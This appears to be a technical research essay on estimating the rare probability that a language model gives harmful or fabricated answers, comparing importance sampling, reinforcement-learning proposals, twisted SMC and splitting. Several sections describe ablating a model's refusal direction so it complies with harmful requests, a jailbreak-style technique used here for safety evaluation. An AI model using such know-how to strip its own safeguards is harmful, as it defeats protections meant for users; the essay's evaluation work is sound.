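The objective gives little reward for covering every route. J is 1 − 9.21β for the ideal proposal and 1 − 9.72β for one that takes only route A. The difference is 0.51β, or about 0.0005 at β = 0.001, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, the two proposals score the same, because any distribution over false answers earns the full reward, even one that always gives the same answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, which the penalty only opposes.

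A slightly higher hit rate can outweigh a lost route. The route A proposal always produces a false answer but misses 40% of the event. When β is below about 0.043, it still has a higher J than a proposal that covers both routes correctly but produces a true answer 5% of the time. Dymetman gives a similar example with five possible outputs, three of which are valid. One candidate distribution is 93% valid and has the right proportions among the valid outputs. The other is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and it scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

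The ideal distribution beats both, so this matters when the model can't reach it. Dymetman argues that it usually can't, and that lowering β then tends to push training towards fewer and fewer valid outputs. He cites several studies in which reinforcement learning improved a model's first attempt at a problem while its chance of solving the problem in many attempts fell, sometimes below the original model's. In those cases, training had made some correct solutions rarer. A proposal that made a harmful route rarer in this way could be worse than naive sampling.

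### When the optimum is lopsided

Researchers often use graded rewards, because a score with intermediate values gives the training something to climb. Grading can make even the perfect solution neglect a route. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work with the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under g, in which Z cancels:

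log[g(x₁) / g(x₂)] = log[m(x₁) / m(x₂)] + [R(x₁) − R(x₂)] / β

Suppose a graded judge gives 1 to false answers that invent a source and 0.5 to those that misread the question (route B), while the researcher counts both as false. With β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of route B by exp(−0.5/0.1) = exp(−5), or 0.0067. This lowers the odds from 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 to 0.0045, and B's share of the false answers from 40% to about 0.45%.

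Importance weights can still correct for that. A sample of a thousand false answers drawn in these proportions would contain four or five from route B on average, and would miss the route only about 1% of the time. At β = 0.05, the same reward gap leaves route B with a share of 0.003%, and 97% of such samples would miss it. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. A reward gap of 0.1 then makes one output about 10⁴³ times more probable than another that started with the same probability.

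*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) is more optimistic about the same formula. It concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because g gives every output that the original model can produce a probability above zero. That is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but 0.003% is little better than zero for anyone drawing a finite number of samples.

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper also overstates the problem for importance sampling. They call a solution diverse if all high-reward outputs have high probability, so they count it as a failure when equally rewarded outputs keep the unequal probabilities they had under the original model. A proposal for importance sampling should keep those unequal probabilities, so with a yes-or-no reward, the optimum they criticise is the right one.

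One of their experiments suggests that training may not reach the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, to answer with either "1" or "2", giving both the same reward. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs produced only one answer by the end. Most settled on "1", which the original model favoured. If the original model favoured "1" heavily, the optimum would too, which might explain those runs. But the optimum never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers, so something in the training itself must have led the other runs to settle on "2".

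### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

Since forward KL is the one that covers every route, an obvious remedy is to reverse the penalty and subtract β × KL(m‖q) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this helps less than people think. The optimum becomes

β × m(x) / (Λ − R(x))

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. They also prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of this objective isn't the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. So the "mass-covering" reputation of forward KL doesn't automatically carry over.

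The library example supports these claims. With the same rewards of 1 and 0.5 and β set to 0.1, 90% of answers under the new optimum take route A and about 10% are not false. Route B has a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the 4 × 10⁻⁵ it has in the target model. With the reverse penalty and the same β, its probability is about 0.26%, some 64 times that in the target model. The two values of β aren't strictly comparable, but changing the strength of the forward penalty makes little difference. Even when the forward penalty is set to give the same overall rate of false answers as the reverse penalty, route B is still slightly rarer than in the target model.

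Not all experiments on language models support this. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a reverse KL penalty led to one style of solution, while a forward KL penalty led to several and gave better results over repeated attempts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL better for mathematics on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and suggests that forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, some training methods may have estimated forward KL by accident when their designers meant to use reverse KL, which complicates the comparison.

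These results may be consistent with the calculation. A forward penalty averages over samples from the original model, so it helps the new model keep solutions that the original produced regularly. A solution style that makes up a tenth of the original's answers will be in nearly every batch. Route B would appear once in 25,000 samples, far too rarely for the penalty to preserve it. None of these experiments trained a proposal to estimate a rare probability, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

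GX-Chen and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the penalty that ties a model to its original version. The abstract of the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states it more carefully, saying that the regulariser shapes both the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. The direction of the divergence still matters when the target is fixed at q*. Minimising forward KL then means making samples from q* as probable as possible under the model, so the model has to give some probability to every route that appears among them.

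### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, a standard tool in rare-event simulation, tries to minimise forward KL without having samples from q*. It needs a score that says how close an output is to the rare event, and it approaches the event in stages:

1. Start with a proposal q that is equal or close to the target model.
2. Draw a batch from q, score every output, and set a level that, say, the top tenth of the batch reaches. If that level is beyond the threshold for the event itself, use the event's threshold.
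3. Keep the outputs that reach the level and give each its importance weight.
4. Fit a new proposal by making the weighted sum of log q_new(x) over these outputs as large as possible.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the event. Then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal to estimate p.

Forward KL comes in at step 4. The only part of it that depends on the new proposal is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q_new(x) over the ideal distribution. The method can't draw from the ideal distribution for the current level, so it approximates that distribution by reweighting outputs from the previous proposal. Angell and colleagues also fit their proposals with a cross-entropy loss.

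The weights correct the proportions among outputs in the batch, but they can't add an output that the batch lacks. Suppose the early rounds mostly found near misses in which the model half-invents a source, and the current proposal takes route B with probability 10⁻⁶. Almost every batch of 1,000 then contains no outputs from route B, and the best fit to such a batch sets route B's share to zero. This makes the true forward KL infinite, even though the estimate from the batch indicates a perfect fit.

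When a batch contains one route B answer, that answer's weight of 40 far exceeds the combined weight of the 999 route A answers, so refitting raises route B's share of the proposal to 99.85%. The next batch then has a 22% chance of containing no route A answers, in which case refitting drops route A altogether. If it contains one or two, refitting brings route A's share back to about 50% or 67%, close to the correct 60%.

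Hackett and colleagues describe a similar scheme for their flows, in which a model trains by forward KL on its own reweighted samples. They note that it has the same difficulty as other methods that train a model on its own samples. They solved this by adding the missing data by hand. The two states of their field are approximately mirror images, so flipping the sign of a sample turns one into the other. No such operation turns an answer that invents a source into one that misreads the question.

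Samples from another source would also help. Nicoli and colleagues recommend training by forward KL on samples from the true distribution, which a slower simulation can provide. They note that someone with such samples can measure most quantities directly, without a trained model. The free energy is an exception because it depends on the normalising constant, which can't be calculated from the samples alone. Similarly, p can't be estimated from a collection of false answers alone, but if the collection includes both routes, a proposal trained on it can cover both from the start.

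### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (twisted SMC) builds the proposal one token at a time. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, and one of its uses is to sample undesirable outputs. A learned function ψ, called the twist, guides the sampling by approximating the prefix value function V up to a constant factor.

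The algorithm keeps K unfinished answers and treats them all alike at each step:

1. It adds a token to each answer, drawn from a proposal. The best choice for a single step multiplies the target model's probability for each token by the twist of the resulting text and rescales.
2. It gives each answer the weight [m(token) / q(token)] × [ψ(text with the token) / ψ(text without it)].
3. It draws K answers from this set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so promising answers get copied and unpromising ones disappear.

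At the last token, the judge's actual verdict replaces the twist. The estimate of p is the product of the average weights at each step. Zhao and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased for any twist, so a bad twist only increases its variance.

Zhao and colleagues train the twist with contrastive twist learning. For each length of text, this method minimises forward KL from the unfinished answers that q* would produce to those that the current twist favours. Training raises the twist on unfinished answers drawn from q* and lowers it on those drawn from the current twisted model. They contrast this with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which they describe as optimising a mode-seeking divergence.

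Because the loss is a forward KL, training requires answers from q*. When the event is too rare to collect them by ordinary sampling, training uses approximate ones from the current sampler and reweights them. As with the cross-entropy method, if the sampler never reaches route B, the training has no examples that would raise the twist on the opening words of a route B answer.

Suppose the twist is accurate for the opening words of route A but 1,000 times too low for those of route B. The proposal then begins a route B answer with probability 0.07% instead of 40%. A run with 1,000 unfinished answers has about an even chance of containing no route B answer. If it contains one, the weights at later steps correct the error, once the text has made the misreading obvious and the twist has risen to its proper value.

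## Proposal families too simple to hold several routes

A proposal can lose a route through poor training, but also because researchers picked it from a family of distributions in which no member covers every route well. In that case, even perfect training on unlimited samples from the ideal proposal doesn't help.

### Two routes and ten independent tokens

Suppose an output has ten tokens and the rare event consists of two outputs, "a" repeated ten times and "b" repeated ten times. The target model produces each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the rare event has probability p = 10⁻⁴. The proposal draws each token independently of the others.

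A balanced proposal draws "a" or "b" with equal probability at every position. It produces "all a" with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and "all b" equally often, so only 0.2% of its samples land in the event. The rest are jumbles such as "abbabaabab". A proposal that always draws "a" lands in the event every time, but its estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. The compromises between the two are worse than the balanced version:

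| Probability of "a" at each position | Samples in the rare event | Chance that 1,000 samples contain no "all b" | Samples needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 38% | 51,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 90% | 240,000 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 99.4% | 4.2 million |
| 0.9 | 35% | practically 100% | 250 billion |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

Naive sampling would need about a million samples. The balanced proposal needs about a twentieth as many, while the proposal that draws "a" 70% of the time needs four times as many as naive sampling, even though it hits the event 14 times as often as the balanced one.

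Changing the training objective only changes which poor proposal the researcher gets. Forward KL is smallest for the balanced proposal, at 9 × log 2 ≈ 6.2. Reverse KL is smallest for a proposal fixed on one letter, at log 2 ≈ 0.69, and is infinite for the balanced proposal because most of its samples fall outside the event. The balanced proposal is also useless for longer outputs, since with 50 positions it would hit the event about once in 560 trillion samples.

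The problem disappears if each token can depend on the ones before it. A proposal that picks the first letter at random and then copies it nine times matches the ideal exactly. Language models already have this dependence, so a proposal made from one is much less limited. But researchers often adjust only a few numbers in such a proposal, which restricts the family in a different way.

### Wu and Hilton's independent-token search

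Wu and Hilton built a proposal that samples each input token independently, to estimate how often random strings make a model output a chosen target token. They used eight distributions of strings, including hexadecimal digits, Python code, and English and Spanish words. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² strings (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then gave each estimation method about 65,000 model calls per target token, too few for naive sampling to work.

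Their first method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). At position i it draws token xᵢ with probability proportional to

mᵢ(xᵢ) × exp(sᵢ(xᵢ) / T)

where mᵢ is the original distribution at that position and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the scores count. The score sᵢ estimates how much the token would raise the target's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. ITGIS draws a batch of 256 strings from the current proposal, averages the gradient of the logit over them, updates the scores and repeats this 256 times. The final estimate of p is the average over all the batches.

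Wu and Hilton point out that sampling each token independently can miss important inputs when tokens interact, for example when a model's target logit is high only if the last two tokens match. With 100 equally likely tokens, a uniform independent proposal produces a match 1% of the time. Always choosing one particular token for both positions produces a match every time, but covers only 1% of the matching pairs.

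Averaging the gradient can also push a proposal that starts out balanced towards one route. Suppose each string has ten tokens, each "a" or "b" with equal probability, and the target logit is (A − 5)², where A is the number of "a"s. The logit is highest when the string is all "a"s or all "b"s. While the letters are balanced, the average gradient favours neither. But if the first batch happens to contain slightly more "a"s, the average gradient favours "a" at every position. The next batch then has more "a"s, which pushes the proposal further towards "a". At T = 1, a typical chance imbalance in the first batch brings the probability of "a" to about 99% within five updates.

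This resembles the collapse under reverse KL, for a related reason. Wu and Hilton note that the exponential form solves the same trade-off as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with T in place of β.

### A random walk over whole strings

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), drops the independence assumption. Its proposal gives a whole string x a probability proportional to m(x) × exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit for that string. This distribution can give high probability to both "all a" and "all b".

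MHIS can't sample directly from its proposal distribution, so it uses a random walk. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk, in the long run, visit strings in proportion to their probability under that distribution. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048.

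The walk may take much longer than that to reach its long-run distribution. In the example above, at T = 1, the "all a" string is about 72 billion times as probable as any one evenly mixed string. A walk that changes one token at a time must pass through an evenly mixed string to reach "all b", and it would be at such a string in only about 1 of every 570 million steps. In a talk about the work, Wu and Hilton say the method yields samples from the proposal "once the walk mixes". If the walks don't mix, some may reach "all a" and others "all b", but how many reach each depends mostly on where they started.

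A walk that stays on one route doesn't necessarily give an estimate that is too low. The weights require the proposal's normalising constant, which Wu and Hilton estimate from the same walk. With that substitution, the estimate of p becomes

Σ exp(−M(x)/T) over the walk's hits ÷ Σ exp(−M(x)/T) over all its samples

A walk that never left the rare event would give an estimate of 1. Wu and Hilton chose T by testing the methods on more common target tokens, which makes this extreme failure less likely.

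They scored each method by R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Layers in the model | Best constant guess | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
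| 4 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's internal activations into two parts, recombines parts from different samples as if they were independent, and counts how often the result would produce the target token. It does this without searching for failures. Importance sampling did better here, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because they might work when finding an actual failure is infeasible.

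ITGIS got worse as the models grew, and MHIS overtook it. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. The gap was widest on a prompt with a repeated pattern, where ITGIS had a loss of 2.30 on the four-layer model and MHIS had a loss of 0.55. ITGIS was still better on Spanish words, with a loss of 1.66 against 2.19 for MHIS.

Lost routes would produce this pattern, but so would a poor linear approximation on a single route, and Wu and Hilton did not count routes. Their scoring also hides any loss that removes the same proportion of the probability for every target token, because they first fitted a correction of the form a × estimateᶜ + b for each method and distribution. If a sampler missed half the probability for every target token, for example, setting a = 2 would correct all its estimates.

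The later methods of Angell, Dorman, Liu, Yang and their colleagues, all from 2026, deal with whole answers instead of single tokens. Wu and Hilton describe the twisted SMC of Zhao and colleagues as a more advanced method related to their own samplers.

### A proposal with three adjustable numbers

Angell and colleagues start from the target model itself, so their proposal keeps the dependence between tokens. They alter the model by removing a "refusal direction". As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in space. Work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 suggested that moving this point along a single line largely controls whether the model refuses a request.

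The pipeline has five steps:

1. Run the target model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. Doing this at many layers and token positions gives many candidate directions. A further 32 requests of each kind serve to choose one whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones much.
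2. Remove a fraction λ of the activations' component along that direction, at every layer and token. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the component is gone.
3. At each token, mix the altered model's probabilities with a share α of the target model's.
4. Generate the first t tokens this way, then switch to the unaltered target model for the rest.
5. Try a grid of values for λ, α and t on 10% of the requests, and choose the combination with the lowest cross-entropy loss, as in the cross-entropy method. Use that one combination for every request.

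Because of the switch in step 4, the proposal and the target model assign the same probabilities after token t, so those factors cancel and only the first t tokens affect the weight. Two harmful answers that share their first t tokens therefore keep the same proportions as under the target model. Routes that differ within those tokens are the ones at risk of being missed.

Suppose a model can answer a harmful request directly, with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, or begin with a refusal and then supply the information anyway, with probability 8 × 10⁻⁵. Both count as harmful under the judge's instructions, because a disclaimer doesn't excuse an answer that contains useful information. Removing the refusal direction might make direct answers common but refusal-first answers 100 times rarer. A set of 1,000 samples from the modified model would then have about a 0.08% chance of containing a refusal-first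 answer, and the typical estimate would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true value.

Increasing λ would make this worse, and reducing it towards zero would bring back naive sampling. Raising α makes refusal openings more likely again, but doesn't guarantee them a useful share of the samples. All three numbers control how much of one alteration to apply and when, so adjusting them can't target refusal-first answers specifically.

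The numbers in this example are invented, but the answers are plausible. Angell and colleagues print a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B that begins with a warning that making a fake passport is illegal, then gives steps "for educational purposes".

Using one combination for all requests restricts the proposal further. The best combination for a request that the model nearly always refuses may differ from the best one for a request that it often answers, and the often-answered requests may dominate the choice. In the cross-entropy loss, the total weight of the harmful answers to a request is, on average, proportional to that request's p. If Angell and colleagues simply averaged the losses over requests, a request with p = 0.1 would count a thousand times as much as one with p = 10⁻⁴.

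### What the agreement with direct counts supports

Angell and colleagues tested the pipeline on the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five models. They drew 1,000 samples per request from the proposal and compared the estimates with direct counts from 10,000 naive samples. Most estimates were close to the counts. In all five models, the tuned proposal had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other values of λ.

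They ran a similar test on two faults, flattering the user and making things up, with 20 ordinary but leading questions for each. Here they steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by adding a direction for the fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

This is good evidence that the method works when harmful answers are common enough to count. A proposal that regularly missed 99% of the probability of harmful answers would have produced estimates far from the counts. Smaller losses are harder to detect. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If importance sampling missed 40% of the probability, its estimate would be 0.0006, which is inside that interval.

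The comparison also leaves out every request for which the direct count was zero. In the repeated-sampling test, the count was zero for about 81 of the 313 requests with Llama-3.1-8B, 228 with Phi-4 and 257 with Olmo-3-7B. If the comparison used the same counts, it covered only about 85 requests for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B. So for these two models, the safest ones, it largely didn't check the method on the kind of request the method was designed for.

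Dropping the zeros also distorts the comparison for requests just below the limit of counting. A request with p = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing any harmful answers in 10,000 samples. When it does, the count gives an estimate of at least 10⁻⁴, so an accurate importance sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful answers, p is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, so keeping the zeros could have exposed estimates that were much too high, though not ones that were too low.

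The estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. At that rate, naive sampling would need about 200 billion answers to expect one harmful one. If an overlooked route had probability 10⁻⁶, the true probability would be about 200,000 times the estimate, and 10,000 naive samples would still contain no harmful answer 99% of the time. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero because the judge marked none of the proposal's samples as harmful. The most harmful rewording for that model had an estimate of 0.14.

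Angell and colleagues checked the highest estimates among the rewordings by drawing 200 answers from the target model, and found reasonable agreement, which supports those estimates. The low estimates might also be correct, since a model may be that sensitive to wording, or they might be too low because the proposal rarely produced harmful answers that the target model can give.

Nobody has tested which explanation is right. Angell and colleagues did not sort the harmful answers into kinds or compare the kinds that the proposal and the target model produced. Collapse may therefore have occurred in their pipeline, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

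### One refusal direction or several

Research on how models refuse gives some indirect evidence. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that no single direction controls all refusals, so removing one may not be enough to release every kind of harmful answer.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found "concept cones", regions of up to five dimensions in which the directions generally control refusal. Larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models.

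They also found several directions that operate independently, meaning that removing one doesn't change how strongly the others appear in the activations at any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once made the model comply with more harmful requests, and removing four or more increased compliance more than removing the usual single direction did.

Another of their experiments is closer to the sampling problem. They drew several directions from a cone in Gemma 2 2B, removed each in turn and kept the most successful answer to each request. For comparison, they removed one fixed direction and randomly sampled the same number of answers. With few attempts, varying the direction produced more harmful answers, which suggests that some directions work on requests where others fail. With many attempts, the advantage disappeared because random sampling also produced successful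 answers.

But several internal directions don't necessarily produce several routes in the outputs. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated by removing the usual single direction, so different directions might lead to much the same text. They list the shared targets as a limitation and say they can't rule out other undiscovered regions that control refusal.

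In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions that lack necessary information. The directions differed considerably, but adding any of them made three models refuse at similar rates. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. These results suggest that the directions all control refusal through the same mechanism.

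But a proposal has to remove refusals, and removing a direction gave a different result. On a shared set of harmful requests that the models normally refused, removing the direction computed from one general safety dataset ended refusals for 12.5% of requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, 14.1% in Llama 3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended refusals for 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, that removing the safety direction made refusals collapse on several safety datasets. If the contrast holds, the choice of requests used to compute a direction matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues drew their harmful requests from three datasets, which should help, but all three contain fairly standard harmful requests.

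On a smaller scale, Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Suppressing internal features associated with refusing harmful requests cut those refusals from 100% to 55% and left refusals to reveal the prompt at 100%. Suppressing features associated with refusing to reveal the prompt cut those refusals to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. But in this second case the model mostly switched from formal refusals to evasive replies. Each test also used only 10 to 20 prompts.

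If a remaining refusal mechanism makes the proposal keep refusing, few samples will be harmful, and the researcher will see the low hit rate. The error is harder to notice if removing one direction releases many harmful answers of one kind but leaves another kind rare. The experiments on refusal measured how often models complied and how they phrased refusals, so they don't show how often this happens, but they weaken the assumption that removing one direction necessarily releases every kind of harmful answer.

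### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in a 2026 post, also rely on a model with its refusal direction removed, but they avoid importance weights. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the two models' logits at each token:

α × original model's logits + (1 − α) × altered model's logits

At α = 1 the blend is the original model, Qwen 3 4B, and at α = 0 it is the altered one. (This α is unrelated to the mixing share in the previous method.) They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they fit a line and extend it to α = 1.

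The family has one adjustable number, α, and the estimate assumes that all harmful answers follow one trend. Suppose a request has two kinds of harmful answer. The first makes up 10% of answers at α = 0.5 and becomes ten times rarer with every further 0.1, reaching 10⁻⁶ at α = 1. The second does not depend on the refusal direction, so its probability is 10⁻⁴ at every α. With 100 samples at each α, a researcher would see almost only the first kind. The points would lie close to a straight line on a log scale, and extending it to α = 1 would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶. The true probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times higher.

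The error has the same direction whenever each kind of answer follows its own straight line on the logarithmic scale and the slopes differ. The total then follows a curve that bends upwards, so a line fitted at low α and extended to α = 1 lies below it. More samples at the same values of α would make the fitted line more precise but would not remove this error. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight-line trend is an empirical observation and may not hold in other settings.

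Their test used requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that the original model refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to separate requests with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples from requests with none. It did this as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, and better than importance sampling. The importance sampling in this comparison drew from the fully altered model, without the partial removal, mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights under control.

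The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the estimates, so dividing them all by 100 would leave it unchanged. A method could therefore score perfectly while missing 99% of the probability for every request.

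## How splitting drops routes that look unpromising early

In its plainest form, splitting draws every token from the target model and decides only which samples to copy and which to discard. It doesn't use a proposal, so a proposal family that is too simple can't hurt it. It chooses which samples to keep using a score that estimates how close each one is to the rare event. If the early part of a route scores badly, the algorithm will probably discard the samples on that route before they reach the event.

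### The algorithm step by step

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, set out the adaptive version for processes that unfold one random step at a time. They had physical systems in mind, but a language model writing tokens is also such a process. The algorithm keeps n samples, known as particles, and works as follows:

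1. Generate n complete samples and score each one after every step. The highest score that a sample reaches along the way is its level.
2. Set a threshold at the k-th lowest level, where k is a fixed number.
3. Discard every particle whose level is at or below the threshold.
4. Replace each discarded particle with a copy of a random survivor, cut off at the first step where the survivor's score exceeded the threshold.
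5. Refresh the copies by finishing each one with new random draws, so that they differ from their parents.
6. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of particles that survived.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the threshold passes a level that every sample in the rare event exceeds. Finally, multiplying the estimate by the share of particles in the event corrects for samples that score highly but fall outside it. If all the particles tie at the threshold, none survives and the estimate is zero.

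Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any score, any number of particles and any k. The proof depends on details that are easy to get wrong. For example, when ties put more than k particles at or below the threshold, the algorithm must discard all of them. In a one-dimensional test with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a version that always discarded exactly k particles gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low. Ties would be common with the StrongREJECT judge, which has only five possible grades.

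### The ideal score and the harm shown so far

The ideal score for an unfinished output is the probability that it will end in the rare event. This probability is called the prefix value function V, or the committor in physics. V is high whenever the event is likely, whatever route the output takes to it. But V is too hard to compute, so researchers need a substitute.

An obvious substitute is to run the judge on the unfinished text, but this measures how much harm the text already shows, not how likely it is to end in harm. Liu and colleagues point out that the difference matters most early on, when many beginnings with very different chances of ending in harm get similar, uninformative scores.

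The library question shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose the judge scores unfinished answers from 0 to 4 for signs of fabrication, with 4 for a false opening date. On route A, the model mentions a source, describes it as a history of the library, names a book that doesn't exist, and takes a date from it. On route B, the model starts writing about the town museum. It usually corrects the mistake or writes that it doesn't know, but 0.4% of the time it gives the museum's date.

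| Beginning of the answer | How often the model writes it | Harm score so far | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Mentions a source | 10% | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Describes it as a history of the library | 1% | 2 | 0.006 |
| Names a book that doesn't exist | 0.1% | 3 | 0.06 |
| Writes about the museum | 1% | 0 | 0.004 |

An answer about the museum is nearly seven times as likely to end in a false date as one that has just mentioned a source. But the harm score ranks the museum answer lower, equal to ordinary correct answers, because it doesn't yet contain anything false about the library.

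### A run with 1,000 particles

We now run splitting on this example with the harm score and 1,000 particles. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fix the thresholds at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which particles must reach in order.

Of the first 1,000 answers, about 100 mention a source and about 10 discuss the museum. Usually none of those 10 ends with a false date, so their level is 0 and the algorithm discards them. From then on, every copy begins with text that mentions a source, and route B can't reappear. The run estimates

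0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 6 × 10⁻⁵

with random error of about 20%. This is the probability of route A alone.

Route B survives only if one of the first 1,000 answers already ends with the museum's date, which happens in about 4% of runs. That answer's score jumps from 0 to 4 in its last sentence, so its level is 4 and it passes every threshold. It represents a thousandth of the total probability because the 1,000 starting answers are weighted equally. In those runs, the estimate is about 0.001 + 0.00006 = 0.00106, more than ten times too high.

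The average over all runs is correct:

0.96 × 0.00006 + 0.04 × 0.00106 ≈ 0.0001

But 96% of researchers who ran the algorithm once would get an estimate that is 40% too low.

Splitting has a relative error of about 200%, compared with 1,265% for the collapsed importance sampling proposal, which made route B rarer than it is under the target model. Splitting stops searching for route B after the first batch, so for that route it amounts to naive sampling with 1,000 answers. The run also generates about 2,700 new endings for its copies, and naive sampling does a little better for similar work, with a relative error of about 164% from 3,700 samples.

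The ideal score would help a lot. Suppose the thresholds are now 0.0006, 0.004, 0.06 and the event itself. The museum answers pass the first two thresholds along with the more promising answers that mention a source, and after two rounds of copying they make up about half the population. There are then around 500 museum answers, each with a 0.4% chance of giving a false date, so a run finds two false dates among them on average. Each adds 0.00002 to the estimate, and most estimates fall between 0.00006 and 0.00012.

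Even so, about one run in seven finds no route B answers. The ideal score for this route jumps from 0.004 to 1 in a single sentence, and no threshold can divide that jump into easier steps. Splitting works best when the probability of reaching the event rises gradually.

### Two channels and a misleading score

Bréhier and colleagues measured the same effect in a physics toy model. A point moves at random over a landscape with two valleys, which are connected by an upper and a lower channel. It starts beside the left valley, and the rare event is reaching the right valley before falling back into the left one. At the warmest of the three temperatures they tested, the probability of this event was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, and crossings through the upper channel accounted for about 70% of that probability.

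They ran the algorithm two million times at this temperature, with 100 particles per run, for each of two scores. One was the point's distance from the left valley. The other was its horizontal position, which doesn't change when the point climbs towards the upper channel. Among the runs with an estimate above zero, the results were:

| | Distance from the left valley | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
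| Runs that used only the upper channel | 45% | 0.08% |
| Their average estimate | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Runs that used only the lower channel | 52% | 98% |
| Their average estimate | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Runs that used both | 3% | 2% |

With horizontal position as the score, a typical run missed the upper channel and gave about a third of the true probability. About one run in 1,250 used only the upper channel, and the estimates from these runs averaged more than 1,000 times too high. They made up about three-quarters of the average over all runs. The library example shows the same pattern, except that here the typical run misses the larger route.

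A researcher who tries both scores with too few runs will get two confidence intervals that don't overlap, and might conclude that the algorithm is biased. Specialists call this "apparent bias". The intervals do overlap eventually, but at a much lower temperature, six million runs weren't enough.

Horizontal position was the worse score, even though it gave an estimate of zero in only 1% of runs, compared with 19% for distance. Many runs that used distance got stuck in a shallow dip in the upper channel, while horizontal position reliably sent particles through the lower one.

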